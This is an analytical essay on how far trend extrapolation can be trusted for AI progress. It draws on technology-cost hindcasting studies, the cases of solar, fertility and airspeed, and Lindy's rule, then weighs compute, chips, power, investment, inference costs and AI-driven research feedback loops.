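METR's trend line covers about seven years of AI models, and many forecasts extend it by another two or three. Researchers can judge how far to trust such an extension by extending past trends in older technologies and comparing the results with what actually happened.

### Tests on past technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, beer and solar power. They tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting: they chose a past date, fitted each formula only to earlier data, and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. They repeated this for other dates.

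Of the six formulas they tried, Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law came close:

- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost fall by a constant percentage each year: cost = B × e^(−rt).
- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is the number of units ever made.

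Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied because production of most technologies also grew exponentially. If production is x = A × e^(gt), then a cost that falls as e^(−rt) under Moore's law also falls as (x/A)^(−r/g), which is Wright's law with w = r/g. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If it rose, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's. METR's line plots capability against time, as Moore's law does with cost, so by itself it cannot show what would happen if spending on AI slowed down.

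A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra adjustable number had let it fit noise in the past data. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that the two laws forecast about equally well, and that when one missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

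Errors grew steadily as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two at 11 years and about five at 21.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for these errors. Their forecasting method was even simpler. They took the latest cost and extended it at the average yearly rate of change over the last few years. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's logarithm of cost equals last year's, plus a constant trend, plus a random shock. Shocks in this model never fade, so one bad year shifts the whole future path. The expected squared error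 is

E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here E is the error in the natural logarithm of cost, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes on record, which must be more than 3. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate and would remain even with a perfect estimate of the trend. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The remaining fraction accounts for estimating K from the same data.

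Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a trend of about −0.10 a year, a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. For a forecast to 2030, τ is 17, so τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. Multiplying by 32/30 gives 27.5. The square root of that is 5.2, and 5.2 × 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.79, or a factor of e^0.79, about 2.2. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), about $0.15 per watt. A typical miss would put the real price at about $0.07 or $0.33.

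The next table gives the typical miss for other horizons and record lengths, keeping K at 0.15.

| Years ahead | 5 changes on record | 16 changes on record | 33 changes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 8.3 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 2.4 |

When the forecast horizon τ is longer than the record m, the slope term is larger than the shock term, so error in the estimated slope matters more than future shocks. Measuring more often within the same period hardly helps, because in this model the slope depends only on the first and last points. METR's record since 2019 is longer than the two or three years over which forecasters usually extend it. The faster trend since 2024 covers only about two yearly changes, which is too few for the formula to give an answer.

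Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. Correcting for this raises the typical miss for solar in 2030 from a factor of 2.2 to about 2.8. With the correction, they estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would be at least as expensive in 2030 as in 2013. Longer records also reduced the errors about as much as the formula implied, so old data were still useful and the trends must have been fairly stable.

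These results probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, but a forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop. One of those dropped was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by about 13% a year. The data also cover only technologies with yearly cost figures, and most come from the database that Nagy and colleagues built, so the two studies rely largely on the same evidence. All of it concerns cost, and nobody has run a comparable test on measures like the time horizon.

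The errors run in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead slightly overestimated progress. But the 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of expert and formula-based forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both underestimated how fast costs would fall.

### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too soon. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer summarize in pv magazine a study of the outlooks that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published between 1993 and 2022. The study found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but that it largely underestimated solar. Even its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 gigawatts (GW) in 2040. According to pv magazine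 USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), installations had already reached 605 GW in 2025, by the IEA's count.

Simply extending the trend would have produced a much better forecast. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues estimated that solar production doubled roughly every three years. The world installed a little under 40 GW that year, and four doublings over the next twelve years would have brought annual installations to a little over 600 GW.

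That trend now seems to be breaking. Installations grew by 12% in 2025, and at that pace they would take about six years to double. The IEA expected about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). A year later, it forecast the same total for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). Both forecasts average about 600 GW a year, no more than was installed in 2025, although total capacity would still rise.

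The agency has wrongly expected solar to level off many times before, but this forecast may not be the same mistake, because others are also reporting a slowdown and giving specific reasons for it. In Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026), the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency expects the world to add less clean power in 2026 than in 2025, the first such drop in five years, mainly because grids cannot carry what the new plants produce. In the first half of 2026, China left unused enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year. Lopez and colleagues expected yearly installations to reach 1,000 GW sometime between 2025 and 2030, so the next few years should show which forecast was better.

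United Nations projections of birth rates have a similar reputation. Demographers measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compared the UN's successive projections with what happened in the countries where fertility fell by the largest fraction between 2010 and 2019. The projections repeatedly showed the decline leveling off. But choosing the countries with the steepest falls more or less guarantees this result, because they are the places where any reasonable forecast was most likely to be too high.

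The world average fertility rate is a fairer test. It fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in the latest figures, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Vistesen, in *Falling global fertility, how far and how fast?*, puts it at 2.57 in 2013. The rate therefore fell by about 0.032 a year both before and after 2013, so on average the decline has not slowed. If it continued at that pace, the world would fall below replacement around 2027, while the UN projects that this will not happen until 2050. The decline must slow eventually, since the same straight line reaches zero children in the 2090s, but the UN may be wrong about when.

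Our World in Data found that most of the UN's past projections of total population differed from the latest estimates by only 1% to 2%, and none by more than 5%. Most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born, so an error in forecasting fertility takes decades to have much effect on the total. A forecast of one quantity can therefore be accurate even when the forecast of what drives it is poor.

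Airspeed, by contrast, did level off. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, describes the record as a series of three or four technologies, such as propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last was the ramjet, which uses the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air. It reached a maximum of about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

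The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was about 41 km/h. The SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h in 1976 and still holds the record fifty years later. The record grew by an average of 6.6% a year between those dates. Had that growth continued, it would have passed 28,000 km/h around 2009, fast enough to orbit the Earth.

Alexander tells the solar and fertility stories to mock people who predict too early that a trend will level off, and he puts Ge and colleagues' sigmoid for METR's data at the top of his list of embarrassing misses. The list can show that such mistakes happen but not how often, because it leaves out the forecasters who correctly predicted a slowdown.

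### The duration rule

Alexander advises understanding the process behind a trend if possible, and otherwise falling back on Lindy's law, the idea that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. So he expects the era to last another seven years "on average" and puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

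The number comes from a short calculation. Let t be the trend's age and T its total lifetime, which nobody knows yet. Suppose that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in that lifetime, so that the fraction t/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The chance that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value itself. So

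P(lasting s more years) = t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, leaving a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). The Wall was then eight years old. Gott reasoned that his visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case its future would be between one third and three times as long as its past. He therefore gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the rule in *Nature* in 1993 and later applied it to Broadway plays, the Conservative government in Britain and the human species. The rule assumes that the observer does not occupy a special moment in time, which Gott called a Copernican principle.

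The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the Copernican argument fails when people apply it to something whose age they know. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but says this applies to something of unknown age. An observer who knows the age should compare it with how long such things usually last. If Π(x) is the proportion that last at least x years, then something that has already lasted t years has a Π(t + s)/Π(t) chance of lasting s more, and the Copernican principle does not affect this calculation.

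To make the point, Caves listed 24 pet dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999. He offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that each of the six dogs older than ten would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each had an even chance of doing so, which gave Gott an expected profit of $3,000 if he took all six bets. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

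The rule holds if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x. Half of the things that reach any given age would then double it. Caves concludes that this form of Π(x) is a sensible guess only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, such as the lifespan of a dog. AI progress has several candidates, including the time needed to build chip factories and power plants and the share of the economy that investors can commit. Those time scales are uncertain, but enough is known about them that Alexander's default doesn't apply.

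The answer also depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that named the field of AI | 70 | 3% | 88% |
| 2012, deep learning's success in image recognition | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 17% |

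Alexander admits that people date the era "sort of arbitrarily", and what counts as its end is just as unclear. His rule concerns how long a trend lasts before it "changes shape", which can include speeding up. METR's doubling time got shorter around 2024. On a strict reading, the trend that began in 2019 ended then, a new one began, and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. But both this figure and the 22% cover acceleration as well as a slowdown, so neither is the probability that AI progress will stall.

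The words "on average" are also wrong. Seven years is the median remaining time, meaning the trend has an even chance of lasting longer than that, but the mean is infinite. The rule gives a 10% chance of lasting more than 63 further years and a 1% chance of lasting more than 693, and these probabilities fall too slowly for the mean to be finite. The mean is the integral of t/(t + s) over all future s. Up to a limit S, this integral equals t × ln((t + S)/t), which grows without bound as S increases.

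Reading "on average" literally, as a claim about the mean, gives a different rule. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the mean remaining life is a fixed multiple of present age. If the multiple is one, the chance that something of age t lasts s more years is (t/(t + s))², the square of Gott's figure. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining time is under three years. Using the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the estimated risk of the trend ending in those two years, and someone who knows only the trend's age has no reason to prefer either.

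Alexander's 22% is best read as a rough reminder that trends of this age don't usually end as soon as someone observes them. It depends too much on arbitrary choices to be as useful as a forecast based on knowledge of AI.

### Extrapolation without a cause

Some people reject extending trends altogether. In a TED talk, the physicist David Deutsch compared predicting that a trend will continue, without a good account of what causes it, to saying that a wizard did it. On this view, a graph gives no reason to expect its line to keep rising because it contains no information about why the line rose. The airspeed record seems to support this view strongly. Its seventy-year history contained no information about air friction, engine limits or military budgets, and anyone who understood those things in 1976 could have made a better forecast than one based on the curve.

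Forecasts based on causal accounts also have a poor record. The IEA had a model of the energy system, but Lopez and colleagues suggest that it left out or underrated things that help an economy absorb solar power, such as home and car batteries and fuels made with electricity. Expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Farmer and Lafond themselves got useful forecasts for dozens of technologies without knowing how each one worked. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* picked, found the magazine's forecasts poor, and suggested watching measured rates of improvement instead.

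Forecasters who reason from causes may tend to predict slowdowns that don't come. They can list the things driving a trend today and see how each might run out, but they can't list replacements that nobody has invented. This bias doesn't justify assuming that a replacement will always arrive in time, since none did for airspeed.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, there is no trend to extend, so forecasters have to reason from things like the computing power of the human brain and the available training data. He points to a 2016 table of important AI abilities that left out programming and question answering. Anyone who had extrapolated from that table would have missed most of the abilities that mattered by 2025.

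But reasoning from first principles can also rely on assumptions made out of ignorance. Erdil estimates the chance of discovering algorithms as good as the brain's by 2030. He assumes that the computation needed for the search is equally likely to lie at any power of ten between the amount used so far (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and an upper limit of 10^45. Using a thousand times as much would cover three of those 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives him about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure should be higher for reasons he cannot quantify. Treating each power of ten as equally likely is much like assuming we are equally likely to be at any point in a trend's lifetime, and it needs the same caution.

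Requiring a full explanation of a trend seems too strict, since Farmer and Lafond's forecasts had none. It is reasonable to ask instead for some idea of what would stop the trend and whether that is likely within the forecast period. A forecaster can have this without knowing what drives the trend.

### Seven tests

The hindcasts, the three cases and the dispute over causes suggest seven conditions for extending a trend:

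1. The measure tracks the thing that people want to forecast. The UN's good population totals did not make it good at forecasting fertility.
2. The record is long relative to the forecast. Looking further ahead than the record looks back makes the answer depend mainly on a poorly measured slope.
3. The result survives a change of curve or starting date. If two reasonable choices give very different dates, the spread between them belongs in the forecast.
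4. Whatever drives the trend can keep going. This requires only a rough account of the causes, including what would happen if money or production slowed.
5. No known ceiling lies within range. A ceiling far beyond the forecast date can be ignored, even though every exponential meets one in the end.
6. Separate measures agree. They should come from different data, since two measures with the same flaw will agree for the wrong reason.
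7. Nobody is both able and motivated to change the course. A government that dislikes where a line is heading may act to bend it.

Solar power in 2013 did well on nearly all of these. Forecasters wanted to know installed capacity, which was what the trend measured, and more than thirty years of data supported a forecast twelve years ahead. Lower costs increased sales, which helped to lower costs further, so the trend had a cause that could sustain itself. Solar supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity, so saturation was a long way off. Cost and production, measured separately, both followed exponentials. Policy was the weakest point, because governments could have cut subsidies or blocked imports. Some did, but enough of them wanted more solar that the growth continued. The exact growth rate also depended on which years a forecaster used, so giving a range of dates would have been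 more honest than giving a single one.

By 2026 the same trend looks much less safe to extend. The choice of starting date matters more, because growth in the latest year was 12%, less than half the 26% implied by the old doubling time. Overloaded grids impose a nearby limit, although new transmission lines and batteries could raise it. pv magazine USA reports that China accounted for nearly 61% of the solar capacity added in 2025, which gives one government unusual power over the global trend. China is already changing its renewable energy policy, and according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), the IEA expects the changes to reduce the country's share of new renewable capacity from over 60% to an average of 53% through 2031. A forecast of flat installations therefore has better support now than when the IEA made similar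 ones a decade ago.

By 1976, the airspeed record had a long enough history to support a forecast decades ahead, but the trend failed other conditions, and this was visible at the time. The record had risen by only 6% since 1965, when it stood at 3,331 km/h, whereas from 1906 to 1965 it had risen by more than 6% a year on average. A forecaster who used only the data since 1965 would have predicted almost no further progress. Going much faster would have required a new kind of engine and materials that could withstand the heat, and extending the earlier trend more than about thirty years would have taken the record past orbital speed, which was a firm limit.

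Other measures were less clear. Concorde had just entered service and more than doubled the speed of passenger flight, but only two airlines ever bought it, and passengers today fly at roughly the speeds of 1960. At the time, it could have looked like independent confirmation that aircraft were still getting faster. In 1967, the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast as the SR-71, though a bomber carried it into the air and its speed did not count towards the record. Physics would therefore have allowed a faster aircraft, at least for a few minutes at a time, but governments were no longer willing to pay for one. That could happen without anyone opposing faster aircraft.

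## Inputs to AI progress and how long they can grow

Forecasters judge whether AI progress could stall, as the airspeed record did, by looking at inputs such as money and chips. They estimate how fast each input is growing and how long that growth can last, then work out what would happen to AI progress if the growth slowed.

### Dividing growth into three parts

Compute is the field's word for the calculations that chips perform in training or running a model. Developers can increase it by spending more or by buying better chips. They can also find methods that need less of it. Effective compute combines all three:

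effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods can match last year's best model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026 the cost of training frontier models was growing 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 5-fold (90% interval 4 to 6). If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 15.6-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, spending would account for 46% of that growth, better chips 14% and better algorithms 40%.

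The algorithmic part is the least certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of 3-fold growth a year for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of making a model. Another estimate for pretraining is 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Together, the low and high estimates for frontier models imply that effective compute could be growing anywhere from 10-fold to 60-fold a year.

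These estimates vary so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually work out how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024, and any error in estimating it leads to an error in the estimate for algorithms. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that put the halving time for required compute at six to eight months, but one is for training, another is for the price of running finished models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei.

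The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale, which is wrong if algorithms improve large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If AI worked like this, a halt in compute growth would eventually halt progress. Perhaps, though, researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale, and would find different ones if compute were scarce.

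### Chips, power, buildings and data

The compute in the largest training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year, their share of the world's AI compute will double every year.

Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while if companies shift compute from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A company in that position could increase its training compute tenfold by giving up experiments entirely. But if the share going to final training runs doubled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over three years.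 Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow towards that of chip supply within a few years, unless chip supply starts growing faster.

Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this, and any slowdown may have come from buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

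The memory shortage is more immediate. Customers have already booked almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (summarized in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*). The research firm Gartner expects little relief from high memory prices before late 2027, and one of its analysts said high prices could last into 2030 (Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*). Gartner forecasts that spending on AI servers will rise 81% in 2027, but some of the increase will go to higher memory prices rather than more compute.

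AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Moody's reports that connecting a data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects are therefore trying to build their own power plants.

A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of those opening by the end of 2028 must be under construction by around the end of 2026. The supply of compute is therefore unusually easy to forecast about two years ahead. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would reach about 6 million H100s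 by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have only 3.7 million by then. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. This slowdown would matter less if companies could divide a training run among several sites.

Some construction is already late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were slow to deliver data center capacity. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Local opposition has also stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 cancellations in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of cancellations over three years. That is small compared with current investment,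 though it could grow.

Data is the hardest input to forecast because few figures exist on how much of it developers buy or make. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress came from filtering the text that models learn from, which Cunningham and colleagues think was a one-time gain. Developers also make exercises for later training, and AI could help produce more of them, probably most easily for tasks like programming, where software can check the answer. A data shortage might therefore slow progress on work that requires judgment while barely affecting the tasks on most benchmarks.

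### How long the money can grow

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned capital expenditure for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By October, the companies' own guidance was $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

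The next table extends the 77% growth to 2029 and compares the results with the size of the US economy. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI-related spending to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of the US economy. This implies an economy of about $36 trillion, which the table uses for every year.

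| Year | Four firms' spending at 77% growth | Share of a $36 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |

Economic growth would lower the last figure, but four firms would still be investing a sum equal to about 10% of the American economy, some of it abroad.

Goldman, Moody's, Fitzgerald and the research firm TrendForce already forecast slower growth for 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the TrendForce forecast.

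| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The same four firms | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion | About 37% |
| Moody's | Six US firms | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion | About 25% |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese firms | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI hardware and intellectual property, annual rate at year's end | Over $900 billion | $1.4 trillion | About 55% |

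Several of these figures are lower bounds, so actual growth could be higher. The forecasts also leave out some large buyers, such as SpaceX. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Together, the companies can no longer pay for this spending from what they earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of the four firms and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, and if those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. That extrapolation was about right. In their latest quarter, the five firms spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's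 *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

They can borrow or sell shares instead. The five firms issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from shares and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. But to keep increasing spending by 77% a year, the companies would soon have to raise far more. LaC News24 also reports a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow, which puts cash flow at about $1 trillion. If cash flow then grew 23% a year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.5 trillion in 2029, and the companies would have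 to raise roughly $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029.

Cash flow could grow faster if AI earned more. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's grew 48% and Amazon's 39%. But Gartner warns that AI revenue won't make all the planned investment profitable, and that companies may have to write down the value of more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by 2030. How much outsiders will lend depends on whether they expect AI revenue to grow enough to justify the investment.

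A funding limit would slow the growth of compute without stopping it, because chips and algorithms would still improve. In the next table, chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, and only the growth rate of spending on training varies.

| Yearly growth in training spending | Training compute | Effective compute | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold, the recent trend | 5.2-fold | 15.6-fold | 100% |
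| 77%, as for capital expenditure in 2026 | 2.6-fold | 7.9-fold | 75% |
| 23%, as for cash flow | 1.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 62% |
| None | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 54% |

The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale, on which AI's measured progress has looked roughly like a straight line. The rows with slower growth are probably too optimistic, because the experiments needed to find better algorithms also take compute.

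### The rising cost of running models

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his main arguments is that much of the progress since 2024 came from letting models reason for longer before answering. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning costs money every time a model is used. If each further gain in performance required ten times as much reasoning, an answer that cost $1 would cost $1,000 after three gains. Developers could make the first few increases quickly because reasoning was cheap to begin with, but they can't keep making it ten times longer.

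*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) supports part of this argument. It found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks depended on using more expensive models. But it also found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. If prices keep falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a result that costs $1,000 now would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two.

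Both findings can be true, because the best available performance can become more expensive while last year's best becomes cheap. Falling prices are good evidence that today's most expensive abilities won't stay too expensive for ordinary use, but weaker evidence against Ord's claim about the next advances, which would have to come from still longer reasoning or from something new. METR's latest results show no slowdown on checkable tasks, but Ord predicted one for 2027 and later, so the results don't yet count against his prediction.

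### When AI does AI research

The calculation so far assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. If AI systems do part of the research, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could speed up even without more money or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the amount by which it improves each year, and C the capability of AI models. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With human labor and compute held fixed, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

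ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how existing methods affect the discovery of new ones. In other industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models find better algorithms.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ/A, which rises only if Ȧ increases by a larger percentage than A. Suppose efficiency is 100 and improves by 10 a year, or 10%. A year later it is 110. If the yearly improvement has risen by only 5%, to 10.5, growth has slowed to 9.5%, and the acceleration dies out. If the improvement has risen by 20%, to 12, growth has increased to 10.9%.

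*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to express a similar condition. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of models. Below 1, its effect fades. AI development could pass this threshold before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be very fast below it. So even if AI was the main reason the pace of progress doubled at Anthropic, as METR believes, the loop there may not be self-sustaining.

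#### Is the loop strong enough?

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, for which they use 6.5. The third is how much more research gets done when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Given the first two values, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

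They estimate that it has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had when it introduced its coding agent in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about that much over 16 points, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Their estimate is probably too high, and faster engineering does not speed up all of research equally, so the true value may be well below 9%.

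The comparison with 15%, however, is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, as in one of the estimates they collected, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. At 2.5-fold growth, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than 3-fold now that companies run so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold too. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both of METR, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026).

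#### What the companies measure

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but most show how much people use it, not how much more they discover. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5% before the company's coding agent came out. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, but the number of useful ideas they have may not have increased as much. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which is also a measure of use.

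Self-reports come closer to measuring output, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, much less than Anthropic's engineers reported. A controlled trial in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is better evidence of research skill, although research involves more than choosing between options.

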